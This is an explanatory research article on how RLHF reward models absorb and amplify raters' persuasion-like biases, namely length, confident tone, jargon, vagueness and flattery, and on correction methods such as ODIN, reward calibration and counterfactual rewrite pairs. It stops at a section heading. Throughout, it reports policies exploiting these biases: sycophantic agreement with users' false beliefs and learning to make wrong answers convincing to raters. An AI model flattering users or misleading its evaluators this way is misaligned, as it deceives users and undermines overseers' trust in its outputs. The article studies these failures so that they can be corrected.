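# Detecting and correcting persuasion-like biases in reward models

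## How a rater's bias becomes part of a learned reward

A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how much a human rater would like the answer. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use reward models because human judgement is slow and expensive. People compare a limited number of answers, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers can then train the language model for as long as they like to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

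A reward model that learns to imitate human judgement also learns its weaknesses. People tend to prefer an answer that is long, neatly laid out, confident or in agreement with them, partly for reasons unrelated to its quality. A rater has a persuasion-like bias when they approve an answer because of a feature that makes it seem better without making it better. Length is the easy case because words can be counted, and researchers have several ways to reduce its influence on a reward model. It is much less clear that those methods work on a confident tone or a skilfully worded bad argument, because these features also influence the person checking the answer.

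### From comparisons to scores

Developers start with a language model that already follows instructions passably. They give it a prompt, sample two answers and ask a rater which is better. The two answers and the rater's choice make up a preference pair. The pair doesn't record the reason for the choice, so the data is the same whether the rater picked an answer because it was correct or because it sounded correct.

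To turn these pairs into scores, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is the logistic function of the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability that a rater prefers either one is 50%. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding ten points to every score changes nothing, because only the gaps matter. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If raters choose A over B with probability p, the gap that fits their behaviour is ln(p/(1−p)).

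Suppose that raters compare pairs of answers that are equally correct, complete and clear, but one is confident and the other is hedged. If they choose the confident answer 55% of the time, a reward model that fits their choices perfectly will score confident answers ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, higher than hedged ones of the same quality.

A bias of that size is ordinary. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 describe 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic in terms of 23 features, then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices with the others held fixed. The largest effects were about six percentage points. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports a similar regression on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots. Length has a coefficient of 0.249, so an answer one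 unit longer on the normalised scale wins about 56% of the time against an otherwise equal rival. Both analyses are observational, so these estimates may partly reflect real differences in quality that the researchers did not measure.

### How optimisation enlarges a small gap

The language model in training is the policy, and the model it started from is the reference policy. Developers adjust the policy to earn a high average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For this objective there is an exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives in the following form (with τ in place of β):

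optimal probability of an answer ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β)

A small β lets the policy move far from the reference policy. If the reference policy in the example writes confidently 20% of the time, the odds of a confident answer are 1 to 4. The optimal policy multiplies those odds by exp(0.20/β).

| β | Factor on the odds | Share of confident answers at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
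| 0.2 | 2.7 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% |

The raters only slightly preferred the confident answer when choosing between two, but optimisation raised the odds of that preference to the power 1/β. This produced confident answers 93% of the time, which no rater had asked for. Rewarding accuracy as well would not reduce this effect if the score adds separate terms for correctness and confidence, and the two are unrelated in the reference policy's answers. Optimisation then increases each separately, and the share of confident answers still reaches 93%. On questions where the raters cannot judge correctness at all, only confidence increases.

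Real training stops short of this optimum. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) treats it as an idealisation with unlimited data and exact optimisation. The paper uses the same mathematics, though its β is the inverse of the one here, to explain why training can make a model agree more with its user's false beliefs. In practice, the effect still appears in the same direction. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained policies on three datasets, including WebGPT, which contains 19,600 human comparisons between long answers to open questions. Raters had preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, almost exactly the lean in the example. With a KL coefficient of 0.04, training raised the average answer from 100 tokens (word fragments) to 230. With a coefficient of 0.12, the average was only 120, but the reward also rose much less.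 A comparison of answers of similar length before and after the standard training showed that only 2% of the gain in reward came from anything other than length.

Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy any further. In best-of-N, they sample N answers and keep the one with the highest score. If the answers in the example differ only in confidence, the winner is confident whenever at least one of the N samples is. That happens 59% of the time for N = 4 and 97% of the time for N = 16. The size of the reward gap doesn't matter in this case, because best-of-N depends only on the ranking. A gap of 0.02 would give the same result as a gap of 2. In practice, answers differ in many ways, and a small gap changes the winner only when the scores are otherwise close.

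### Amplified and inherited bias

The reward model in the example fits its raters perfectly, so its bias comes from them. This is inherited bias, in which a reward model relies on a feature that its raters also wrongly reward. In amplified bias, the reward model gives a feature more weight than its raters do.

A reward model can amplify a rater's bias during its own training, before any policy trains against it. On WebGPT, always choosing the longer answer would match the raters only 55.7% of the time. Yet when Singhal and colleagues used a reward model to score sets of eight answers to the same question, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.72. They also measured the model's margin, the preferred answer's reward minus the rejected answer's, on each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the margin stayed near zero. Where it was large, it correlated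 closely with length, and most of the confident mistakes were on pairs where raters had preferred the shorter answer. They interpret this to mean that the model learns little from most comparisons and relies on a minority of easy ones, where length happens to predict the raters' choice.

Comparing a reward model's preferences with those of ordinary people can reveal this kind of error. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models and human judges on counterfactual pairs, two versions of one answer rewritten to differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. The features were length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. Averaged over all five, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for the human judges, a mild dislike, and +0.36 for a reward model.

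The judges were not the raters whose choices had trained the reward models. In a sample of the training data, the answer with jargon had won 54.4% of the pairs in which only one answer had any, and the answer with list formatting had won 65.5%. The new judges, who saw jargon in isolation, liked it less than the original raters had. So part of what looks like amplification could be a difference between two groups of people, or between judging jargon on its own and judging it mixed with everything else in an answer.

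The result was different for agreement with the user. The reward models favoured the agreeable version about as often as the human judges did, which is reassuring only if the judges were right. If flattery swayed the judges, the reward models learned the same bias, and comparing the two will not reveal it, however many pairs the researchers collect.

Adding more raters does not remove a bias they share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), which proposes a hypothesis and has no experimental results yet, explains why. The paper is about annotators who work under stress, but the reasoning applies to any shared bias. Errors that are independent and lean in no particular direction average out as labels accumulate, but if raters err in the same direction, the average converges on the wrong value, and a larger dataset only makes the estimate of that wrong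 value more precise.

Measuring agreement between raters does not reveal a bias they share. If two independent raters each choose the confident answer 55% of the time, they will agree on 50.5% of pairs, which is indistinguishable from coin-flipping in any dataset of normal size. If they each choose it 90% of the time, they will agree on 82% of pairs, and a developer would probably take that for good data.

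Finding an inherited bias therefore requires a reference other than the raters' own judgments. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between what developers want (say, a correct answer), what raters with limited time approve, and what the reward model scores highly. Comparing the reward model with its raters can expose amplified bias, but measuring inherited bias requires comparing the raters' judgments with correct answers. For a program, a full set of tests can check correctness. For a question about a long text, several careful readers with no time limit can settle the answer, as they did for one of the datasets on which Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. Such references are too expensive to produce for every training pair, and many ordinary requests, such as advice on a letter, have no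 agreed answer.

Persuasion-like bias is harder to detect than padding mainly because it can affect the raters whose votes are used to check for it. People who compare two versions of a text, one padded with empty sentences, have a fair chance of noticing the padding. But if they compare a hesitant and an assured version of the same claim, and assurance makes them believe things, their votes will confirm the bias. The distinction isn't exact, since raters can also prefer longer answers, but the more a feature works by changing what raters believe, the less useful their votes are for detecting the bias.

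### From counting tokens to judging arguments

Length is the easiest feature to measure, because a tokeniser counts it exactly. Formatting is almost as easy, and LMSYS measured it by counting headers, lists and bold passages. Length was also by far the strongest feature in the LMSYS regression, where the formatting features had coefficients of 0.031 or less once length was included.

Measuring how confident an answer sounds takes some interpretation, because a list of phrases such as "I think" and "certainly" catches only the plain cases. Measuring emotional tone raises the same problem. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which extended the Chatbot Arena analysis to tone in April 2025, used a language model to sort answers into five categories from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But in the regression that also accounts for length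 and formatting, a very positive tone has a coefficient of only 0.03, compared with 0.24 for length, so other features of very positive answers may explain much of their advantage.

It is also less obvious what to measure for confidence than for length. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In the human preference data, raters also slightly favored plain text over emphatic text and marked hedging down. The "confident" answer in the 55% example is therefore best understood as an answer without hedges, and a detector that looked for words like "definitely" would miss most of the effect.

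Whether an answer is vague or contains jargon depends on the reader and the question. "Hemodynamic" is jargon in advice about jogging but the right word in a cardiology report. A word list can't detect vagueness, because vagueness comes from what an answer leaves out. Jargon and vagueness matter for persuasion because readers can mistake style for knowledge. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) hypothesizes that raters take complex language as a sign of an intelligent author and consider assertive statements more likely to be true.

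Agreement is even harder to detect because it depends on what the user said as well as on the answer. The same sentence can agree with one user and contradict another. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Even a perfect detector of agreement would not detect it, because sycophancy also depends on whether the user was right.

Misleading argument has no surface mark. A false answer backed by a selective quotation and smooth reasoning looks just like a well-supported true one, so telling them apart requires checking the quotation and following the reasoning. A detector that could do this reliably would be a better judge than the raters, and developers might as well use it in their place.

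### What a correction can throw away

Each of these features sometimes goes with real quality. A longer answer may contain more evidence, and a list can make the steps of a recipe easier to follow. Technical terms can be more exact than everyday ones, and a general answer may be the honest one when nobody knows the specifics. Users are often right, and agreeing with them is then accurate. The techniques that make a false argument convincing, such as quoting sources and anticipating objections, also help a reader follow a true one.

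Even for length, nobody knows how much influence on the reward is right. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a way to remove the correlation between length and reward, acknowledges that the true correlation between length and human preference may not be zero, because people often favour detail and sometimes ask for it. Overcorrection removes real information about quality or creates the opposite bias.

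Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs of answers until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy at predicting human choices also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Part of the loss may come from having less data. On technical questions labeled by Stack Exchange votes, accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%. Yet the policy trained against this balanced reward model wrote much shorter answers, and language models standing in for raters preferred it to the ordinary policy 57% of the time. Accuracy on human labels is an imperfect measure of success here, because a reward model that stops copying a bias will agree less with the people who have it.

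A reward model should treat confident wording differently in right and wrong answers, so removing the effect of confidence altogether would be the wrong goal. *One Bias After Another* (2026) specifies that a reward model that can tell right from wrong on a task should score a direct correct answer at least as high as a hedged correct one, both of these above any wrong answer, and a hedged wrong answer above a direct wrong one. All the reward models in its tests favoured direct wrong answers, and their accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained a hedge. A flat penalty on confident wording would help with wrong answers but do harm with correct ones, where the direct version deserves the higher score.

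## Separating length from quality with two reward heads

A developer who wants shorter answers can subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every token, but must choose the size of that penalty. If it is too small, the bias remains, and if it is too large, the reward model favours answers that are too short. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tries to avoid this choice by training the reward model itself to separate length from quality. The paper dates from February 2024 and its experiments use a small model from that period, so it is best read as a historical starting point. But researchers were still comparing newer methods with it in 2025, and its formulas do not obviously restrict the method to length.

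### One network, two scores

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. The network turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers called features. The last layer, called the head, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. ODIN has two heads that use the same features. One produces a quality score, r_Q, and the other a length score, r_L.

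Training uses the same preference pairs and the same Bradley-Terry formula as an ordinary reward model, except that the sum of the two scores has to predict the rater's choice:

ranking loss = −log σ([r_Q + r_L] for the preferred answer − [r_Q + r_L] for the rejected answer)

Here σ is the logistic function. This loss does not determine how the heads should divide the score between them, so Chen and colleagues added a term that does:

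length loss = |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)

The symbol ρ is the Pearson correlation. It is 1 when two quantities rise together along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. The length loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score follows length perfectly. The last term concerns the heads' weights, W_Q and W_L:

orthogonality loss = |W_Q · W_L|

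The orthogonality loss is zero when the two heads' weight vectors are at right angles, so that the heads respond to different directions in the features. The network could trivially satisfy the length and orthogonality terms by setting every weight in the quality head to zero, so the researchers normalise the weights of both heads. The full loss adds the length losses for the preferred and rejected answers and the orthogonality loss to the ranking loss. In the main experiments, each added term has a weight of 1.

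After training the reward model, the developer discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality head's score, r_Q, alone. The training data reflects the raters' preference for long answers, and a reward model with only one head could fit that preference only by building length into its score. With two heads, the length head can fit the preference for length while the quality head fits the rest.

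### Why a correlation near zero is not enough

Chen and colleagues built ODIN and an ordinary reward model from Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot. They trained both on about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations that people wrote and ranked. Raters preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. The rank correlation between length and reward (Kendall's τ) was 0.422 for the ordinary reward model and 0.008 for ODIN's quality head, whose Pearson correlation with length was −0.03. ODIN predicted the raters' choices almost as accurately as the ordinary model did (69.2% versus 70.1%).

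A τ of 0.422 means that the longer of two randomly chosen answers has the higher score about 71% of the time. At a τ of 0.008, the figure is 50%, which suggests no preference for length. However, the same paper reports that ODIN scored the raters' preferred answer higher in 82.4% of pairs where that answer was the longer one, but in only 45.4% where it was the shorter one. These figures imply that ODIN scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of these pairs overall, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model.

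Length has almost no relation to reward across the whole test set, yet the longer of two answers to the same prompt usually wins. This is probably because the length loss measures correlation across a batch of answers to different prompts, while the ranking loss depends only on the gap between two answers to one prompt. The network can therefore raise or lower all the scores for a prompt without changing the ranking loss. If it lowers the scores of every answer on prompts that call for long answers, it can remove much of the correlation without changing which answer wins. Such a shift would not affect best-of-N's choices, because best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt.

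Longer answers may be better more than half the time, so 73% isn't necessarily too high. But a correlation near zero does not show that a reward model's scores are unaffected by length. Anyone who adapts ODIN to another feature should also measure the correlation within each prompt.

The policies are better evidence that the method has an effect. Chen and colleagues trained many of them with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and ReMax, and asked GPT-4 to compare their answers with Vicuna's on 300 prompts. They showed GPT-4 each pair in both orders, because its verdict can depend on which answer comes first. GPT-4 also tends to favour long answers, so they plotted each policy's score against the average length of its answers and compared the best score each method reached at a given length. They gave the ordinary reward model extra help, including a length penalty, a cap on the reward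 and a larger search over training settings. ODIN's best policies still scored higher at every average length from 210 tokens upwards (Vicuna's average was 220).

Eight college students then compared answers to 60 prompts from policies with similar average lengths. They preferred ODIN's answers, and the margin grew with length. They had been told to favor brief answers without unnecessary jargon, which may have helped ODIN a little, though matching the lengths limits that advantage. In one example, asked to prove that 3 + 5 = 9, the ODIN policy corrected the sum in 18 tokens. A policy trained with the ordinary reward model and a length penalty padded the same correction to 69 tokens, ending with an offer of further help.

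### What other methods assume about length

ODIN penalises only the linear part of the relation between length and reward, although the rank correlations also fell to nearly zero in its test. Other methods make different assumptions about the form of length bias.

The earliest of these methods, *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), trains a large reward model together with a much smaller one and multiplies their outputs to predict the rater's choice, an arrangement called a product of experts. The small model has a higher learning rate, and the researchers add random noise to its input to blur the meaning of the text. They assume that these conditions will lead the small model to learn crude patterns such as length, leaving the large one free to learn the rest, so the method does not count tokens. As in ODIN, they discard the small model, which is supposed to hold the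 bias, before training the policy.

This removed only some of the bias. The rank correlation with length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for reward models built on BLOOMZ, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for those built on LLaMA. One reason to doubt the assumption is that the small model predicted raters' choices almost as well as the large one, to within about a percentage point in the paper's ablations. Either both models relied mostly on crude patterns, or the small one had also learned something about quality, which the method then removed. The approach is attractive for correcting a bias toward confident tone because it needs no measure of tone, but it gives the developer little control over what the small model learns.

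Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, leave the reward model unchanged and correct its scores afterwards. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

score = true reward + b(length)

The calibration estimates b from a large set of scored answers. At each length, it fits a straight line through the scores of answers of similar length, giving more weight to answers closer to that length and less to answers with unusual scores. The fitted value is the typical score for an answer of that length. If long answers typically score 1.3 and short ones 0.8, the calibration subtracts 0.5 from a long answer's lead over a short one. Because each line covers only a small range of lengths, the overall curve can bend.

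The calculation works only if the bias changes gradually with length, there are enough answers at every length, and answers of different lengths are equally good on average. If long answers are better on average, the method counts their extra quality as bias and removes it.

Across 33 public reward models, calibration reduced the average strength of the rank correlation between length and score from 0.29 to 0.02. A fixed penalty reduced it only to 0.21, partly because it made some models favour short answers and a few already favoured them. The same penalty had no useful effect on one model and made another worse, since reward models score on different scales. When Huang and colleagues chose training examples for policies using the calibrated scores instead of the original ones, length-adjusted win rates, as judged by GPT-4, were about 9.5 points higher for Llama 3 8B and 7 points higher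 for Gemma 2 9B.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, from May 2025, describes a way to learn the shape of the bias while training the reward model. A small network learns to predict the reward model's score from the answer's length alone. The reward model then trains on the raters' choices while lowering the correlation between its scores and those predictions. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps, so the small one can follow the bias as it changes. The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly. A fixed penalty per token would therefore be too weak for short answers or too strong for long ones.

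The same paper re-tested ODIN on two newer models. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B, where the last two columns describe the answers that each reward model picked out of eight:

| Reward model | Accuracy when raters chose the longer answer | Accuracy when raters chose the shorter answer | GPT-4 win rate, adjusted for length | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.9% | 47.6% | 62.9% | 179 |
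| Length penalty | 79.4% | 51.8% | 62.7% | 158 |
| ODIN | 76.8% | 56.7% | 63.5% | 168 |
| Fitted curve | 69.1% | 66.4% | 66.7% | 123 |

Raters preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs. The accuracies imply that the ordinary reward model preferred it in roughly 69%, ODIN in 63% and the fitted curve in 54%. ODIN did better on the other model, Qwen2.5-7B, where it raised the win rate from 68.3% to 71.4%, while the fitted curve raised it to 72.6%. The researchers were testing their own method against a rival, so the exact margins warrant some caution. Still, ODIN left a clear preference for the longer answer within pairs, as it had in its own test data.

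### Correcting the judge instead of the reward model

Researchers also use regression to remove the effect of length from evaluations. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted GPT-4's verdicts with this formula:

P(model beats baseline) = σ(model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term)

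The model term captures the model's overall quality, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The coefficient φ gives the effect of length. The function tanh flattens out, so each extra stretch of text matters less than the one before. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length difference to zero and recalculate the win rate.

Before the correction, the win rate of one version of GPT-4 ranged from 22.9% when the prompt asked for concise answers to 64.3% when it asked for detailed ones. Afterwards, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and the human ranking on Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

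The correction can give a model too much credit for bad short answers. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for good answers about as long as the baseline's. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9%. Because all the short answers were bad, the regression could not separate the effect of length from that of quality, and it attributed the losses to length. Limiting the size of φ lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) raises the same issue for ordinary use, since estimating the effect of length on a model's win rate requires both long and short answers from that model, and AlpacaEval does not check whether it has them.

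Chatbot Arena's style control applies a similar regression to human votes. It measures the difference in length between two answers as a share of their combined length, so 500 tokens against 520 counts as almost equal and 20 against 40 as a large gap. It measures differences in headers, lists and bold passages the same way. The control changes the ratings calculated from the votes but not the votes themselves. When LMSYS introduced the control in August 2024, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

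The site, now called Arena, still calculates a style-controlled ranking for text. In *Text style control is out of sync*, a post on the page for Arena's public dataset, the user andreferretti pointed out that Gemini Flash 3.5 was in the website's top ten but missing from the data, and a maintainer added it. The complaint suggests that the website's ranking also uses style control. Arena has also begun to offer rankings that are not based directly on votes. According to its *Product Changelog*, it added a ranking by factual accuracy in July 2026 and, later that month, one that uses reward models built from millions of its users' preferences. Like any others, those reward models can learn the voters' biases, and correcting the leaderboard's ratings does not correct the reward models.

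### Replacing the token count with a score for confidence

All of these methods except the product of experts need a number for each answer, but their formulas don't require it to be a length. Huang and colleagues also calibrated their 33 reward models for headers, lists and bold text. This raised accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers, by an average of 1.86 points. Chen and colleagues left other biases to future work. A developer could, for example, train a classifier to rate how confident an answer sounds and use its score in place of ODIN's token count.

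The classifier has to be able to score every answer. This is harder for confidence than for length, because a poem or a block of code has no obvious level of confidence. A medical answer may be firm about the diagnosis and tentative about the dose, and a single score would average the two. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used five tone labels from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are enough for a regression on votes. They suit Huang and colleagues' calibration less well, because it relies on many closely spaced values and could compute only five averages from five labels. This is probably the easiest problem to tolerate, since a developer could apply the correction only to factual questions.

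The scores also have to be accurate, and Arena's post reports no check of Gemini's labels against human ones. If 30% of the variation in the confidence scores is random error, a regression of reward on those scores will recover only 70% of the true effect, and subtracting that estimate will leave 30% of the bias. In the earlier example, confident answers scored 0.20 higher than hedged ones of the same quality, so the correction would leave a gap of 0.06. With β at 0.05, the optimal policy would then write confidently 45% of the time, compared with 93% without the correction and 20% with no bias.

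ODIN's penalty handles random error better. If the errors have no pattern, a reward with no correlation to the noisy score also has no correlation to true confidence. But classifiers tend to make systematic errors. If the classifier only detects words like "definitely", the reward model could bring the correlation to zero by scoring those words lower while still rewarding plain assertion. Training a policy on this reward would then lead it to use more plain assertion.

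A more serious problem is that confidence and quality usually go together. Good writers tend to be confident when they know the answer. Suppose that 70% of confident answers in the data are correct but only 50% of hedged ones are, and that a reward model gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.2 for a confident tone. Confident answers will then average 0.9 and hedged ones 0.5. The calibration treats the whole gap of 0.4 as bias, although half of it comes from the confident answers being correct more often. Subtracting 0.4 from every confident answer has this effect:

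| Answer | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Correct and hedged | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong and confident | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Wrong and hedged | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The reward model used to favour confidence by 0.2 and now penalises it by 0.2. This overcorrection would teach a policy to hedge correct answers. ODIN would give the same scores if its quality head kept the full point for correctness, because a confidence penalty of exactly 0.2 brings the correlation to zero in this data.

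Length has this problem too, but it is more plausible that long and short answers are about equally good than that confident and unsure ones are. Adding a measure of quality to the regression would help, but the developer would then need to know which answers are correct. Leaving out a variable can change the other coefficients a lot. In LMSYS's regression, the coefficient for lists was 0.111 when length was left out and 0.031 when it was included, so most of the apparent effect of lists came from the length of the answers that contained them. A coefficient for confidence would absorb part of the effect of correctness in the same way if correctness were left out.

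The developer could also change the data. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* suggests prompting models for longer or shorter answers when a benchmark has too few of either. For confidence, the developer could similarly have a model write an assured and a hedged version of each answer with the same facts, so that correctness no longer varies with tone.

Even with perfect scores and balanced data, these methods assume a relation that doesn't fit confidence. They differ on whether the effect of length is a straight line or a curve, but every correction that uses a measured length treats it as a bonus that depends on length alone. The right reward for confidence also depends on whether the answer is correct, which no function of the confidence score alone can account for. Because confident answers are more often right, even a reward model that handled confidence perfectly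 might show some correlation with it, and ODIN's length loss, adapted to confidence, would train that correlation away.

The effect of tone can also depend on the request. In Arena's data, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to users who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. Neutral answers lost to both very negative and very positive ones, so a linear correction for tone would miss the pattern. A single curve would apply the same correction to an insult the user asked for and to a rude answer about tax.

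Chen and colleagues' test would also be less informative if applied to confidence. They compared policies that wrote answers of similar length, so padding could not decide the result. A developer could likewise compare two policies that sound equally confident on average, but one might be confident when it is right and the other when it is wrong. A judge who cannot check the answers would rate them about the same.

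## Rewritten answer pairs that expose jargon, vagueness and flattery

The corrections for length require a measurement of every answer, and nobody has a reliable measure of jargon or vagueness. Counterfactual pairs don't require one. A language model rewrites an answer to add jargon, and the reward model scores both versions. If the rewrite changed nothing else, the difference between the scores is the effect of the jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models this way for length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery (agreeing with the user and validating their views). They then used similar rewrites to retrain the reward models.

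### Rewriting an answer twice

Language models rarely change only what the instructions ask them to change. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that did the rewriting here, also tends to correct spelling mistakes. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed how much this can distort a measurement. They took film reviews, added typos to those that began with a vowel, and had GPT-4o rewrite each review to start with a consonant if it had started with a vowel, and vice versa. The first letter should not affect a reward model's score. But one review with typos in 30% of its words scored −7.6 and its rewrite scored −5.6, because GPT-4o had corrected the spelling. Comparing the two would wrongly suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

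To fix this, the researchers have GPT-4o rewrite the rewrite so that the review starts with a vowel again. This third version also has no typos and also scores −5.6. RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, which gives the correct answer of zero. As the researchers added more typos, the estimate from a single rewrite moved further from zero, while RATE's stayed close to it.

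The proof that RATE finds the true average effect requires two assumptions. The accidental changes must not depend on whether the rewrite adds or removes the feature, and they must add the same amount to the reward whether or not the feature is present. Typos probably satisfy the first assumption, but jargon may not. Bharadwaj and colleagues give an example in which a nine-word sentence about exercise, blood pressure and weight becomes a 15-word sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". If adding jargon usually lengthens an answer and removing it shortens one, the second rewrite can't cancel the difference in length. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the quality of a rewrite, and they judged their own rewrites by reading them.

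RATE estimated much smaller effects of length on several leading reward models than a plain comparison of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. The developers of one of these models had tried to remove several biases, including length bias. By RATE's estimate, they had achieved less than it first seemed, and may have taught the model to penalise complexity.

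Bharadwaj and colleagues followed the same procedure. GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote the answer to add a feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it, and the two rewrites became the counterfactual pair. The instructions for length ask for a longer or shorter answer and no other change. The ones for vagueness are much looser. To add vagueness, GPT-4o has to mention many aspects of the topic without detail, and to remove it, GPT-4o has to go deeper into the most relevant aspect at about the same length. The two versions therefore contain different information, and a reader could reasonably want either. (The appendix also prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing lists should be, presumably a copying error.)

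### Skew and miscalibration

Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the version with more of the feature. If the model scores the jargon version higher in 6 pairs out of 10, its skew for jargon is 60%. The human judges have a skew too, and Bharadwaj and colleagues treat the human skew as the target, because people may have good reasons to prefer a feature such as a list.

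Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the reward model and the majority of the judges choose different versions. It can vary even when the skews stay the same. Suppose the reward model chooses the jargon version in 6 of 10 pairs and the majority of the judges choose it in 3. If those 3 are among the reward model's 6, they disagree on the other 3, and miscalibration is 30%. If those 3 are all pairs in which the reward model chose plain language, they disagree on 9 pairs, and miscalibration is 90%.

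It helps to know how much disagreement chance alone would produce. If the reward model's skew is m, the judges' skew is h, and their choices are unrelated, they will disagree on this share of pairs:

m(1 − h) + h(1 − m)

With skews of 60% and 30%, that comes to 54%.

### How the models' preferences differed from people's

The study has 100 pairs for each feature. The questions for length, lists and jargon come from Chatbot Arena. Testing for flattery requires a user who expresses an opinion, so the researchers generated questions such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The questions for vagueness are about research on language processing, and people wrote most of them.

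Three people judged each pair. They could call a tie and had to explain their choice in writing. For four of the features, the judges were British and American participants from Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. The vagueness questions required expert knowledge, so three of the researchers judged those pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork preference dataset. They also asked three general-purpose language models from 2024 and early 2025 (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) which version was better.

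On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The figure was over 50% for both vagueness and jargon, 40.6% for flattery and 12.6% for lists. The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the reward models were close to indifferent, choosing the version with it 47.5% of the time, but people disliked it and chose that version 20.9% of the time. At those rates, two unrelated sets of choices would differ on 48.5% of pairs. The actual figure was over 50%, so the reward models' choices about jargon seem to have had nothing to do with people's.

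Reward models and general-purpose models differed most on flattery. The reward models preferred the flattering version slightly less often than people did. The three general-purpose models preferred it about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Many developers now use general-purpose models in place of human raters, and on this evidence the models' labels would contain more flattery bias than human ones.

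The human figure of 50% is less reliable than it looks, however. The paper measures agreement between judges by counting a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%, so three people tossing coins would score 75% on average. The judges scored 74.1% on flattery and 71.9% on length, after the researchers excluded ties and fully split votes. Flattery had 15 of these excluded pairs, and the formula for miscalibration, as written, counts a pair without a majority as a preference for the plain version. If the majority votes on flattery are mostly chance, even a perfect reward model would disagree with nearly half of them. The 50% might also be an average of strong, opposite tastes, with some people liking agreement and others finding it grating.

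Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but those judges had designed the study and could probably recognise the vague version. Independent experts who didn't know the hypothesis would have made this result more convincing. In one example of a failure, the question asks how researchers have studied clarification questions, which a chatbot asks when a request is unclear. Most of the human judges preferred an answer that discusses particular kinds of model, but the reward model gave a higher score to one that has eight headings and says little under each. The second answer does look worse, but the question asks for an overview, and a student new to the subject might want the eight headings.

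### Adding the feature to the losing answer

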